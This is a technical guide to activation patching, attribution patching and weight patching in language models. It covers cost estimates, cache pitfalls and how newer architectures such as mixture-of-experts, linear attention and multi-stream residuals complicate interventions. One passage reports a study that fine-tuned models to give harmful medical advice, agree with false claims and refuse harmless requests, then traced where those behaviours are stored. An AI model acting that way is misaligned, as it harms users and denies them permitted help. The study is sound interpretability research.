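Denoising copies clean activations into a corrupted run to test whether they are sufficient to restore a behaviour. Noising copies corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether the originals were necessary to maintain it. *How to use and interpret activation patching*, which uses these terms, warns that the two are not symmetric.

The guide's toy example is a network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds when both words are present. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring the head's output has no effect, because the neuron still doesn't receive "Peace". Restoring the neuron's output alone brings back "Prize". Corrupting finds more than restoring in this case, because corrupting the head, the neuron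 or either word destroys the answer.

Redundant components produce the opposite pattern. If either of two heads can supply the answer, breaking one has no effect, while restoring either one recovers the answer. Real models contain backup heads that become active when another head fails. In one case cited in the guide, they compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so a researcher who broke the main head would see only about 30% of its contribution.

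The vector restored at a late layer comes from a run in which every earlier component worked normally, so it already contains their results. A successful restoration there therefore doesn't show that the earlier layers are unimportant.

When both prompts name a landmark, a single patch can suppress "Rome" and restore "Paris". It can also suppress "Rome" without restoring "Paris", for example if two components must represent the same city and the patch changes only one of them. The logit difference rises in either case, but the separate log-probabilities of the two cities show which happened.

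The guide recommends confirming a finished explanation by corrupting every component outside the proposed circuit at once, over a wide range of prompts, and checking that the model still does the task. This test takes far fewer runs than the search, because each prompt needs only one patched run. Passing it shows that the circuit is sufficient, though a smaller one might also be.

### Swapped prompts, noise and zeros

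Some early studies created the corrupted run by adding random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, which avoids the work of finding an aligned second prompt. *Towards Best Practices* compared this method with swapping in a different subject, using GPT-2 XL, 145 pairs of factual prompts, and noise three times the standard deviation of the token vectors. With noise, the effect of restoring MLP outputs at the last subject token peaked clearly around layer 16, but the peak almost disappeared with swapped subjects. Across different settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects.

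The paper found a likely reason in GPT-2 small, using sentences in which the model must name the person who receives something. In normal sentences, certain heads put 58% of their attention on the right name. Swapping the names moved that attention to the other name, as expected. Adding noise split it between the two names (26% and 21%), which didn't happen in normal sentences. Restoring the heads that control this attention fully recovered the logit difference (1.04) when the names had been swapped, but brought it to only 0.49 with noise.

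Noise therefore seems to damage the mechanism as well as remove the information. It doesn't always exaggerate the peaks, since swapped prompts gave sharper ones in some arithmetic tasks, but it is still the second choice, for use when no aligned pair of prompts exists.

Setting activations to zero has a similar drawback. An activation at "Colosseum" may record that the text is English, the subject is a landmark and the sentence concerns a location. Zeroing removes all of this, and zero is an arbitrary value for the model. Using the average activation over a dataset is slightly better. A swapped prompt lets the researcher choose one thing to change and controls for the rest. Replacing the Colosseum with the Eiffel Tower traces the landmark, while replacing "city" with "country" traces which fact about the landmark the model retrieves.

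These recommendations come from experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters, and the 2023 experiments tested only restoration. The 2024 guide added the distinction between restoring and breaking. More recent studies have applied exact patches to models of 32 billion parameters. They have also extended the method to pairs of models by copying values from a fine-tuned model into the original model on the same prompt.

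### How the KV cache can cancel a patch

Suppose a researcher patches the vector at "Tower" after layer 20. The layers above compute new keys and values from it, and later positions pick up the change by attending to them. If the program instead takes the keys and values for "Tower" from an unpatched run's cache, the patch doesn't reach later positions. It then has no effect on the answer, and the heatmap shows a zero that could be mistaken for a real result.

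A patch at the last position of the prompt can fail less obviously. It changes the first generated token directly, but the model reads that position from the cache when it generates later tokens. If the cache still holds the unpatched values, the patch directly affects only the first token. It is also easy to make the opposite mistake with a hook that patches "the last position", because it fires again for each new token and overwrites that token's activation too.

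Prefix caching in a serving engine can hide tokens from a patching hook, just as it can from a capture hook. The engine may also store the patched keys and values and reuse them for the next request with the same text, because it identifies stored text only by its tokens. A baseline run that was meant to be clean then contains the previous patch. The same problem can occur when running the Transformers library in a loop, because each run adds to the cache object it receives. Each patched run therefore needs its own copy of the cache.

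For short prompts with a single-token answer, the easiest solution is to turn caching off. A self-patch won't reveal a stale cache, but the alignment test for prompt pairs will, because a stale cache keeps the output at "Rome" when it should change to "Paris".

In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) deliberately replaced the cache to test whether a fine-tuned behaviour arises while the model reads the prompt or while it writes its answer. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B separately on 12 tasks, training small adapters and leaving the original weights unchanged. Then they had the original model generate text from the fine-tuned model's cache, and vice versa. They replaced the cache for every prompt token except the last, for the whole prompt, or for both the prompt and the generated tokens. For each task, they used 43 to 150 prompts and sampled 20 answers per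 prompt.

| Trained behaviour | Original model with the fine-tuned cache | Fine-tuned model with the original cache |
|---|---|---|
| Conventions (answering in German, refusing harmless requests) | mostly shows it | mostly loses it |
| Dispositions (giving harmful advice, agreeing with false claims) | often shows it | mostly loses it |
| Capabilities (extracting records, parsing commands, transcribing pronunciation) | mostly doesn't | mostly keeps it |

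Qwen2.5 fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The original model gave none on its own, but it gave them 4.8% of the time when it used the fine-tuned model's cache throughout. Much of this effect came from a few positions, mainly in the system prompt and chat template. Those tokens were the same in every training example, which may be why training stored the behaviour there.

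The result depends on the learning rate used in training. At the researchers' normal rate, the model trained to answer in German stopped doing so when it used the original cache. At ten times that rate, 64% of its answers were still German. Some patches also damaged the output. In the command-parsing task, 17–41% of answers fell into repetitive loops when the fine-tuned model used the original cache throughout. The models tested have at most 8 billion parameters, so the pattern may differ in Muse Glimmer or Kimi. Even so, someone who patches only the generated tokens could miss a behaviour that the model stored while reading the template.

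### Counting the runs

A model with 48 layers and a prompt of 20 tokens has 960 places to patch in the residual stream. Each requires a separate patched run, so 100 prompt pairs require 96,000 runs. For the same prompt length, Muse Glimmer, with 52 layers, requires 1,040 runs per pair, and Kimi K2.6, with 61, requires 1,220.

Smaller components raise the count quickly. Muse Glimmer has 32 attention heads per layer, or 1,664 in all, and 19,968 MLP neurons per layer, or about a million. Path patching, which lets a patch affect only one chosen later component, tests pairs of components. It can show whether one head influences the answer directly or through another head. The number of pairs of heads in different layers is

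32² × (52 × 51)/2 = 1,357,824

The table converts runs to time using prompts of 20 tokens and Goodfire's processing rate for Kimi K2 Thinking, which is 1,750 tokens per second per GPU.

| What the study patches | Muse Glimmer, runs per pair | 100 pairs, one GPU | Kimi K2.6, runs per pair | 100 pairs, eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, each layer and position | 1,040 | 20 minutes | 1,220 | 3 minutes |
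| Heads, all positions together | 1,664 | 32 minutes | 3,904 | 9 minutes |
| Heads, each position | 33,280 | 11 hours | 78,080 | 3 hours |
| Neurons, all positions together | 1,038,336 | 14 days | depends on the experts used | |
| Paths between heads | 1,357,824 | 18 days | 7,495,680 | 12 days |

The only published timing for a model of similar size supports this. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) reports that 256 exact patches took 3.5 to 6.5 seconds in each tested layer of Qwen3-32B, including a gradient estimate, or 39 to 73 patches per second. At that speed, the first Muse Glimmer row would take 24 to 44 minutes. A dense model in large batches could also run several times faster than Goodfire's rate, so these times are only accurate to within a factor of a few.

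The times assume large batches. When Muse Glimmer processes one 20-token prompt alone, the GPU spends most of its time reading 56 GB of weights, which takes 17 milliseconds on an H100 even at full memory bandwidth. Python overhead makes 50 milliseconds more realistic, so the first row takes 87 minutes. If a single pass through Kimi takes 0.2 seconds in a program without a serving engine's optimisations, its first row takes almost seven hours on eight GPUs. Kimi's three-minute estimate therefore requires a tool that can apply a different patch to each request in a batch.

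### Running fewer and shorter runs

The researcher can fill in some cells with zero without running anything. In the ten-token Colosseum grid, the first word is the same in both prompts and nothing precedes it, so its whole column is zero. The five shared words after the landmark have identical starting vectors, so patching those vectors has no effect. In the last row, only a patch at the final position can affect the final logits, so the other cells are zero. These rules cover 66 of the 530 cells. It is still worth running them once, because a value above the noise floor in any of them means that the code has a bug.

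A patch also leaves earlier layers and earlier positions unchanged. The program can therefore start from the saved residual stream at the patched layer and reuse cached keys and values for the positions before the patch. Each shortcut saves about half the work on average, so using both cuts the computation for a full grid to about a quarter. Caching a shared prefix saves more. If a 300-token instruction precedes every 20-token question, each run processes 20 tokens instead of 320. This is safe because every patch comes after the cached part.

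Searching coarsely first reduces the number of runs the most. *How to use and interpret activation patching* suggests starting with the residual stream, then patching individual components, and leaving paths until last. In Muse Glimmer, patching the residual stream at every fourth layer takes 260 runs per pair. If this shows that information about the city moves from the landmark to the final position within one group of four layers, patching the heads in those layers at three positions takes another 384 runs. The total is 644 runs per pair, compared with 33,280 for patching every head at every position. With this coarse-to-fine search, 100 pairs take about 12 minutes.

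A coarse search can miss important components because two heads in the same group may have opposite effects that cancel out, and backup heads can mask each other's effects. Patching several layers together can also produce a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. In GPT-2 XL, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* found that windows of 3, 5 and 10 MLP layers gave peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sums of the single-layer effects. A window's result applies only to the window as a whole, so the researcher has to patch single layers before attributing the effect to one of them.

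### Estimating every patch from one gradient

Attribution patching avoids most of these runs. Let h be an activation in the target run, δ the source activation minus h, and M the output measure. A Taylor expansion gives the true effect of the patch as

M(h + δ) − M(h) = δ · ∇M(h) + ½ δᵀHδ + smaller terms

where ∇M is the gradient, which records how fast M changes as each number in h changes. H is the matrix of second derivatives, which records how the gradient itself changes. Attribution patching keeps only the first term.

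The procedure takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The first forward pass runs the source prompt and saves its activations. The second runs the target prompt and keeps the intermediate values needed to compute gradients. The backward pass starts from the logit difference and produces the gradient at every layer and position. The researcher then multiplies each gradient by the corresponding δ and adds up the products.

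For Muse Glimmer, three passes replace the 1,040 runs needed to patch the residual stream. The backward pass also gives the gradients for all 1,664 heads and all million neurons, so searching over them takes almost no extra compute. Estimating every neuron's effect for 100 pairs takes minutes, whereas exact patching would take two weeks.

### Where the estimate fails

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found two ways attribution patching can miss important components. One is saturation. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens, and the first has a score 8 higher than the second. The first token receives 99.97% of the attention, and small changes in the scores hardly affect that share, so the gradient is only 0.000335. A patch that reverses the scores moves nearly all the attention to the second token. The first token's share changes by −0.999, but the linear estimate is −16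 × 0.000335 = −0.005.

Cancellation can also make the gradient estimate inaccurate. Suppose a head directly raises the logit difference by 2, and the gradient predicts that the head also lowers the difference by 1.9 through a later head. The estimated total effect is 0.1. If the head actually lowers the difference by only 1.2 through that route, the true total is 0.8, so a moderate error in one route makes the estimate eight times too small.

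Kramár and colleagues' corrected method, AtP\*, addresses both problems. For queries and keys, it recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the linear estimate only for the rest of the computation. For cancellation, it repeats the backward pass, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averages the sizes of the estimates. That takes 52 backward passes for Muse Glimmer, still far fewer passes than a full set of patches would need. Kramár and colleagues also give a way to bound the probability that the method has missed an important component.

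Integrated gradients is a more general repair. It moves the activation from its target value to its source value in S small steps and averages the gradients along the way:

effect ≈ δ · (1/S) Σₖ ∇M(h + (k/S)δ)

In the saturation example, some steps fall in the middle range where attention changes quickly, so the average captures most of the change. Computing this average takes S backward passes for each component.

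*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured the errors by comparing estimates with exact patches in models of up to 9 billion parameters. It also tested a correction that adds the second-order term ½ δᵀHδ in one step or in five. The table gives the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. "Names" is the task of choosing which of two people receives something.

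| Model and task | Uncorrected | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too expensive |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | too expensive |
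| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | too expensive |

Factual recall, the task in the Colosseum example, has the worst errors, and the corrections barely help. The test may be harsher than a normal study because it replaced a token with a random one instead of a matching landmark. According to the paper's text, one corrective step reduces the error on attention heads by 72–90%. But only one of the fourteen model and task combinations in its main table shows a reduction that large, and about half show less than 30%.

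Attribution patching can rank an important component too low for a researcher to notice it. One head in GPT-2 has the seventh-largest true effect in the names task, but attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and so ranked the head 27th. A researcher who checked only the top 20 would have missed it.

Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the layers after the patch. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the patched neuron, and the two were almost uncorrelated, so corrections based on the neuron alone increased the error. This diagnosis is more useful than the second-order correction, which takes a forward pass and two backward passes for each component, while an exact patch takes one forward pass. Integrated gradients with ten steps takes even more compute, about 25 GPU-days per task on an 8-billion-parameter model. Exact patches are a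 better use of that time for anyone who can write to the activations.

Zhang and colleagues, who include both of those researchers, take that approach. They patch 256 neurons per layer exactly and estimate the effects of the rest from gradients. Some of the patched neurons are a sample with small, medium and large estimates, and the median error in that sample is used to correct the estimate for every unpatched neuron. The other patched neurons are those with the largest estimates. In Gemma-2-9B, this left 17–26% less error than patching only the neurons with the largest estimates for the same computing time. In Qwen3-32B, where 256 neurons are 1% of a layer, the improvement was 14–18%.

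They also tried reusing corrections across prompts, which cut the error in average effects by 75–79% on factual prompts but raised it by 52% for Qwen2.5-7B on the names task. Where reuse helped, they project that it would take 500 to 2,700 prompts to save as much compute as learning the corrections uses, so a study with 100 pairs would do better to run more exact patches.

Attribution patching's accuracy on one model is also weak evidence of its accuracy on another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared its estimates with the exact effects of patching in two models that control robots. In GR00T N1.7, the correlation was 0.946. In π₀.₅, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect for changes to direction words, but exact patching found a negative effect.

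A sensible plan for Muse Glimmer is to estimate the effect of every head at every position, then run exact patches on the 100 with the largest estimates and on 100 others chosen at random. For 100 prompt pairs, this takes 20,000 runs, or about four minutes at the rate above. The random group shows how much the estimates miss.

### Patching weights

Activation patching finds where information matters while the model runs. It doesn't show which weights acquired the behaviour in training, because a head may only pass on what earlier layers produced. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, test this with two versions of a model, one before and one after training to follow instructions. They copy the weights of one component c from the trained version into the original and run both on the same prompt:

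E_w(c) = (F_patched − F_original) / (F_trained − F_original)

F measures how closely an activation in a middle or late layer points in a direction associated with following the instruction.

On prompts that ask for an answer in capital letters, activation patching mainly identified attention heads in the middle layers of Llama-3.2-3B, while weight patching mainly identified neurons in early layers. Disabling a few of those heads badly damaged the behaviour, but restoring them alone recovered little of it. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more. Sun and colleagues conclude that the early neurons probably carry the trained behaviour and the heads gather and route it.

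Exact weight patching is slow, but it can also be approximated with gradients. On three consumer GPUs, testing every neuron of Llama-2-13B took 20 days, while the gradient version took 28 seconds. The two methods' top 1,000 neurons overlapped by 49%, down from 80% for the 3-billion-parameter model. For attention heads, about two thirds of the top 20 matched at every model size.

The method requires both the base and fine-tuned versions of a model. Moonshot has released both for Kimi K2, but the researcher must either store two sets of a trillion weights or load the swapped pieces one at a time.

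### What a backward pass requires

Computing gradients restricts the choice of software. A backward pass needs intermediate values that an ordinary forward pass mostly discards after use, and every operation needs a rule for passing gradients to its input. Serving engines normally turn gradient tracking off, and many of their fast kernels have no backward rule. Many low-bit kernels also lack one. Gradients can still pass through layers with low-bit weights if the kernels support it, because the weights stay fixed and only the activations need gradients. Some PyTorch libraries for 4-bit models have this support, since people use them to train adapters.

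For Muse Glimmer at 16 bits, the extra memory can be estimated from the layer sizes. For each token, a layer has to keep about 13,300 numbers for its two normalisation steps, 8,700 for attention and 59,900 for the MLP, which comes to 82,000. Then

82,000 × 2 bytes × 52 layers = 8.5 MB per token

A 20-token prompt needs 170 MB, which is negligible beside the 59 GB of weights. A batch of 64 such prompts needs 11 GB and still fits in the 21 GB free on an H100. A single 2,000-token prompt needs 17 GB, which leaves little room for anything else. Checkpointing keeps only each layer's input and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. This reduces the 17 GB to about 1.4 GB plus the working memory for one layer, but adds roughly one more forward pass.

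A common mistake is forgetting to turn off gradients for the weights, which PyTorch calculates by default. For Muse Glimmer, these gradients would take another 59 GB of memory. With the weights frozen, the researcher must mark the starting vectors as needing gradients, or PyTorch records nothing and the backward pass stops with an error.

Kimi is harder because its 4-bit weights no longer fit on eight H200s once they are unpacked to 16 bits. A custom program could unpack one layer's experts at a time, about 34 GB spread over eight GPUs, and unpack them again during the backward pass. The gradient would still miss some effects, because it is computed as if every token keeps the same experts after the patch. For a study of the residual stream, exact patches avoid these problems, and 100 short prompt pairs need only 122,000 of them.

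## Model architectures that complicate interventions

Researchers developed most patching methods on models such as GPT-2. In those models, every token passes through the same weights, attention covers all earlier tokens, and a single residual vector at each position carries everything from one layer to the next. Muse Glimmer still mostly works this way. Many of the larger open-weight models released in 2026 do not, so a hook that works on Muse Glimmer may overwrite only part of what their later layers receive.

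| Model | Feed-forward layers | Attention | Residual path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | dense | local and global | one stream |
| Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 | 8 of 384 experts | latent | one stream |
| GLM-5.3 | mixture of experts | sparse | probably one stream |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | mixture of experts | 34 linear layers, 11 latent and sparse | four streams |
| DeepSeek V4 | mixture of experts | compressed, partly sparse | several streams |
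| Kimi K3 | 16 of 896 experts | 69 linear layers, 24 latent | Attention Residuals |

The table's entry for GLM-5.3 is based on indirect evidence. According to its model card, *GLM-5.3*, it has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and the card cites the technical report *GLM-5* (2026), which describes sparse attention. Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* lists parallel residual streams among the Flash model's differences from GLM-5.2, so GLM-5.3 probably has a single stream. GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash need different patching code despite their similar names. For a model outside the table, such as Mistral Large 4, readers can check the configuration file.

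Researchers can check their hooks in all of these designs by running the alignment test for prompt pairs at a middle layer instead of the first, because a hook can pass at the first layer and still fail at layer 40. They copy the source prompt's whole state at the middle layer into the target run, at every position. If the resulting logits don't match the source run's, the hook has missed part of the state.

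### When a patch changes the experts

For a vector h, a mixture-of-experts layer computes

y = Σₑ gₑ(h) Eₑ(h), summed over the experts e in S(h)

where S(h) is the set of experts the router selects, gₑ is the weight on each one and Eₑ is its output. (This leaves out the shared expert.) A patch changes h, so it can change all three. If a researcher patches position 5 of the ten-token Colosseum prompt after layer 20 of Kimi K2.6, the change can reach 41 later layers at six positions. That is 246 of the run's 600 routing decisions.

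The researcher can let the routers respond, or force them to keep the experts and weights from the unpatched run. Free routing measures the whole effect of the patch. Frozen routing measures the part that passes through the same experts as before. A third run can isolate the effect of the experts by leaving the vectors unpatched and forcing the routers to use the choices from the free patched run. Here is an invented result:

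| Vector at the patched site | Experts and weights in later layers | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| original | original | −5 |
| patched | original (frozen) | −1 |
| original | from the patched run | −4 |
| patched | from the patched run (free) | 1 |

The full effect is 6. Patching the vector with frozen experts gives 4, changing only the experts gives 1, and the remaining 1 appears only when both change. Free routing is the better default for tracing information, because frozen routing makes experts process vectors that the router might never have sent them. A large gap between the free-routing and frozen-routing results means that the patch works partly by changing the experts. The usual size of this gap in models as large as Kimi appears to be an open question. Rounding alone also changes some experts, so the number of changes is meaningful only when compared with the number in a self-patch.

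Other studies intervene on the router itself. *RouteVerify* (2026) copied a router's raw scores from one example to another and let the model select experts by its normal rule. The selection changed in 63 of 64 cases for Gemma and 61 for Nano, but only 49 for GPT-OSS. In the other 15 GPT-OSS cases, the patch could change only the weights on the same experts. The study recorded which experts the model used after each patch. Without that record, a researcher could mistake a patch that left the selection unchanged for evidence that the selection has no effect.

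*Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) replaces one selected expert with an unselected one at each of up to three chosen layers, and the model recalculates the weights for the new set. The experiment fixes the experts at all three layers in every run, even at layers where it replaces none. Otherwise a replacement at one layer could alter the selection at the next, making the effect of one replacement hard to separate from the effect of two.

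Other interventions are gentler or narrower. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) raises or lowers an expert's score in proportion to the standard deviation of the scores at that router, because the range of scores varies widely between routers. A stronger version sets the score to the highest or lowest of any expert. Forcing a router to select an expert changes more than forcing it to exclude one, since a router typically selects only four or eight. *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) scales down one input to a router and recomputes only that router. This shows how much the choice of experts depends on that input, but it can't show whether the choice affects the answer, because later layers never receive the change.

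According to the developer's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the first few layers of DeepSeek V4 choose experts by a fixed function of the token's number, whatever its vector contains. A patch therefore can't change which experts these layers use. The alignment test also fails, even for prompts that line up perfectly, because a Colosseum run given the Eiffel Tower's starting vectors still uses the experts assigned to the pieces of "Colosseum" in these layers. The researcher has to give these layers' routers the source prompt's token numbers as well, or run the test above these layers.

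### Compressed, sparse and linear attention

In Kimi K2.5's latent attention, each head has one matrix, U_K, that turns a token's stored compressed vector c into a key and another, U_V, that turns it into a value. Leaving out position, the score for a query q is

q · (U_K c) = (U_Kᵀ q) · c

Chen, Choudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos*, explain that models normally use the left-hand form during prefill and the right-hand form during decode. Both give the same attention pattern, which a researcher can recompute from saved queries and compressed vectors. But in the right-hand form, heads don't have their own keys and values, so a hook that patches one head's keys works on the prompt but has no keys to patch once the model starts generating text.

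Replacing c works in both phases and changes the keys and values of all 64 heads. To patch a single head, the researcher can replace its query or its output. In K2.5, a complete replacement must also include the 64 extra numbers stored for position, because the model calculates them from the same residual vector as c. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Kimi K3 has no positional encoding, so its latent layers don't store these extra numbers.

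Moonshot changed those layers in K3.1 Pro, whose weights it released on 4 November 2026. Sparse attention now replaces full latent attention in 24 of the 93 layers. A small component called the indexer scores every earlier token, and the layer computes ordinary attention over only the highest-scoring ones. In the version in DeepSeek's report, which scores compressed blocks of tokens, the score of item s for token t is

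I(t, s) = Σⱼ wⱼ(t) · max(0, qⱼ(t) · k(s))

where j runs over the indexer's heads. K3.1 Pro selects up to 2,048 positions per query, so in a shorter prompt it can select every token and the Colosseum experiment is unaffected. In a longer text, the attention pattern is exactly zero for every token the indexer leaves out. Patching such a token's value has no direct effect on t in that layer. Patching its residual vector might, because the new vector also changes the token's indexer key and can bring it into the selection. As with experts, the researcher can let the selection respond or hold it fixed, and should save the list of selected positions in either case.

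DeepSeek V4 compresses groups of tokens before attention, so its pattern covers blocks instead of tokens. It alternates between two kinds of layer. Lockwood, in *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, gives the settings: one kind merges every 4 tokens into one entry and selects the top 1,024 entries, and the other merges every 128 tokens and attends to all the entries. In the first kind, neighbouring entries overlap, and each one draws on 8 tokens:

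Cᵢ = Σⱼ Sᵃⱼ ⊙ Cᵃⱼ + Σⱼ Sᵇⱼ ⊙ Cᵇⱼ

The first sum runs over the current four tokens and the second over the previous four. S holds learned weights, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number.

In the ten-token prompt, the first entry covers "The" and the first three pieces of "Colosseum". The second covers the last piece and "is in the", but also draws on the first four tokens. If the final token puts a high weight on the second entry, the attention pattern doesn't show whether that weight comes from the landmark or the words after it. The prompt is too short to give the 128-token layers a complete block to attend to. Both kinds of layer also keep uncompressed entries for the most recent tokens, so information about the landmark can still reach the final position through those entries after a compressed one is overwritten. Each entry serves as both key and value, so a patch can't replace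 one without the other. The simplest place to change all of these entries together is the residual state entering the layer, from which the model computes them.

Linear attention has no attention pattern at all. In Kimi Delta Attention, which K3 uses in 69 layers, each head keeps a matrix S of fixed size and updates it at every token. Chen and colleagues give the update as

uₜ = βₜ (vₜ − (DₜSₜ₋₁)ᵀ kₜ)

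Sₜ = DₜSₜ₋₁ + kₜuₜᵀ

oₜ = Sₜᵀ qₜ

D makes old contents fade, and β sets how strongly the head writes. The bracketed term subtracts what the matrix already returns for the key kₜ, so a new value overwrites an old one stored under a similar key.

Writing out all the updates from an empty matrix gives something that resembles a pattern:

oₜ = Σᵢ aₜᵢ uᵢ, with aₜᵢ = qₜᵀ Dₜ⋯Dᵢ₊₁ kᵢ

These weights can be misleading. Suppose two tokens have the same key of length 1, the query equals that key, D multiplies everything by 0.9 and β is 1. Then u₁ = v₁ and u₂ = v₂ − 0.9v₁. The weights are 0.9 and 1, but the output is 0.9v₁ + (v₂ − 0.9v₁) = v₂, so the first token contributes nothing. A heatmap of these weights would therefore be poor evidence about K3, and replacing a token's key or value and rerunning the updates from there is better. The layer also blends each query, key and value with those of a few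 preceding tokens, so a patch made before that step changes several positions.

The other place to intervene is the matrix S itself. Swapping S after the last piece of "Colosseum" for the matrix from the Eiffel Tower run replaces what that head carries forward from all five tokens so far, so it can't target just one of them. A full cache swap, like the one Loos and Eberle performed on smaller models, would have to exchange these matrices in 69 layers and the stored latent vectors in the other 24.

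During prefill, K3's kernels process tokens in chunks and don't store the matrix after every token. To save or replace the matrices after the fifth token, a researcher can run the first five tokens as a separate call, then continue with the rest. Chen and colleagues report that vLLM keeps saved copies only every 32,000 tokens and at the ends of prompts, so a shared prefix should end where a prompt ends. If each of K3's 69 linear layers has 96 heads of size 128, one 32-bit copy of all the matrices takes 96 × 69 × 128² × 4 bytes, or 434 MB.

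### More than one vector per position

Attention Residuals change how information moves between layers, which is separate from how it moves between tokens, as *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out. Moonshot's Kimi Team argued in *Attention Residuals* (2026) that the usual running sum buries the work of early layers, and replaced it with a weighted average:

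hₗ = Σᵢ αᵢₗ vᵢ, with αᵢₗ = softmaxᵢ(wₗ · norm(vᵢ))

Here l counts attention and feed-forward parts separately, v₀ is the token's starting vector and vᵢ is the output of part i. Each part has its own learned vector wₗ. To save memory, the block version of this design adds up outputs within a block of layers and applies the weighted average to the block totals. A part in block n therefore receives a mixture of

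b₀, b₁, …, bₙ₋₁ and the unfinished total of block n

where b₀ is the starting vector again. The team found that about eight blocks kept most of the benefit.

A hook that overwrites hₗ changes the input to only one attention or feed-forward sublayer. The next sublayer computes a new mixture from the stored blocks, which the hook hasn't changed. Overwriting the unfinished total has a larger effect but still leaves the other stored vectors intact. In the sixth block, a sublayer can draw on seven vectors: the starting vector, five finished blocks and the unfinished total. If it weights them equally, replacing only the unfinished total replaces a seventh of its input. To match an ordinary residual patch, the researcher must replace all seven vectors at that position. The starting vector is easy to forget, and every later layer can use it to recover the original token.

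In the team's published pseudo-code, a layer returns the list of blocks first and the partial sum second, so the patching hook from the previous section would try to copy a list and stop with an error. Patching only the second item would avoid the error, but the measured effects would be too small.

Capture is easier because a finished block equals the running total at its last layer. One total after each of K3's 93 layers, plus the starting vector, is enough to rebuild the state at any layer. That is 94 × 7,168 = 673,792 numbers per token, the same as for an ordinary model of that depth. The researcher also needs to know where the blocks end, which varies between models. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a model from outside Moonshot, describes blocks of four transformer layers. A logit lens has to form the same kind of mixture before the unembedding, because the model's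 output step draws on all the blocks.

The design also allows finer experiments. Replacing a finished block's output while holding everything else fixed tests whether that output matters later. Setting one weight αᵢₗ to zero and rescaling the others cuts a single route between a block and a later part, which requires path patching in an ordinary model. The weights can be read for each token, though a high weight doesn't prove that the model uses the information it receives.

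DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.3-Flash take a different approach, called hyper-connections, which keeps several residual streams side by side. The constrained form that they use comes from *mHC* (2025). With n streams of width d stacked in a matrix X, the update in DeepSeek's report is

Xₗ₊₁ = BₗXₗ + Cₗ Fₗ(AₗXₗ)

A combines the streams into one input for the layer F, C distributes the layer's output back over the streams, and B mixes the streams with each other. The entries of B are never negative, and each row and column sums to 1. The model computes part of A, B and C from X, so they differ from token to token.

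A hook on the layer's input reaches AₗXₗ, a single vector of the usual width. Overwriting it changes that layer's output, but BₗXₗ still carries the old information past the layer. Replacing only one stream also leaves old information in place. If Bₗ keeps 70% of each stream and takes 10% from each of the other three, then after one layer, 30% of what the patched stream carries over comes from streams that still contain information about the Colosseum. The researcher therefore has to replace all of Xₗ at that position. With four streams of width 7,168, that is 28,672 numbers, or 57 kB per token and layer at 16 bits, four times as much as for a single stream.

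In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained and released a 781-million-parameter model with four streams to test how it uses them. In one experiment, they copied one stream at one layer from one prompt to another that differed by one word. Streams 0 and 2 had more effect on the output than streams 1 and 3, and stream 2 remained influential well into the middle layers. They measured the effect by KL divergence because the model recalled too few facts for them to use a logit difference, with only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts passing their check.

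In a second experiment, they set two streams to zero, restored one of them, and calculated how much of the damage this repaired:

recovery = 1 − KL(one restored) / KL(both removed)

When streams 1 and 3 were removed, restoring stream 3 repaired 82% on average and restoring stream 1 repaired 67%. For streams 0 and 2, the figures were 81% and 75%. Peng and colleagues interpret this as redundancy. Across all pairs, the averages ranged from 58% to 84%. As with backup heads, removing one stream can therefore understate how much it matters. Streams with similar contents were not always interchangeable, so measuring similarity cannot replace intervening.

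Peng and colleagues froze A, B and C at their original values for the removal experiments. This isolates the content of the streams but excludes any effect that comes from changes in the mixing. Freezing experts involves the same choice. Zeroing a stream also has the usual drawbacks, and a small model that knows so few facts may use its streams differently from DeepSeek V4. Two more studies from 2026, by Alimaskina and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues, examine how trained models use multiple streams, according to *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026).

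### Tool support for new designs

Serving engines can support a new design very quickly. LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* (2026) announced that SGLang could run DeepSeek V4 on its release day, including its attention, parallel streams and 4-bit experts. That is enough to generate text, but for capturing and patching, someone must also decide which tensors make up the state and name them. A tool that offers "the residual stream after layer 20" is designed for models with one such vector. On Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4, it might return a layer's input or one stream, and either could have the expected width.

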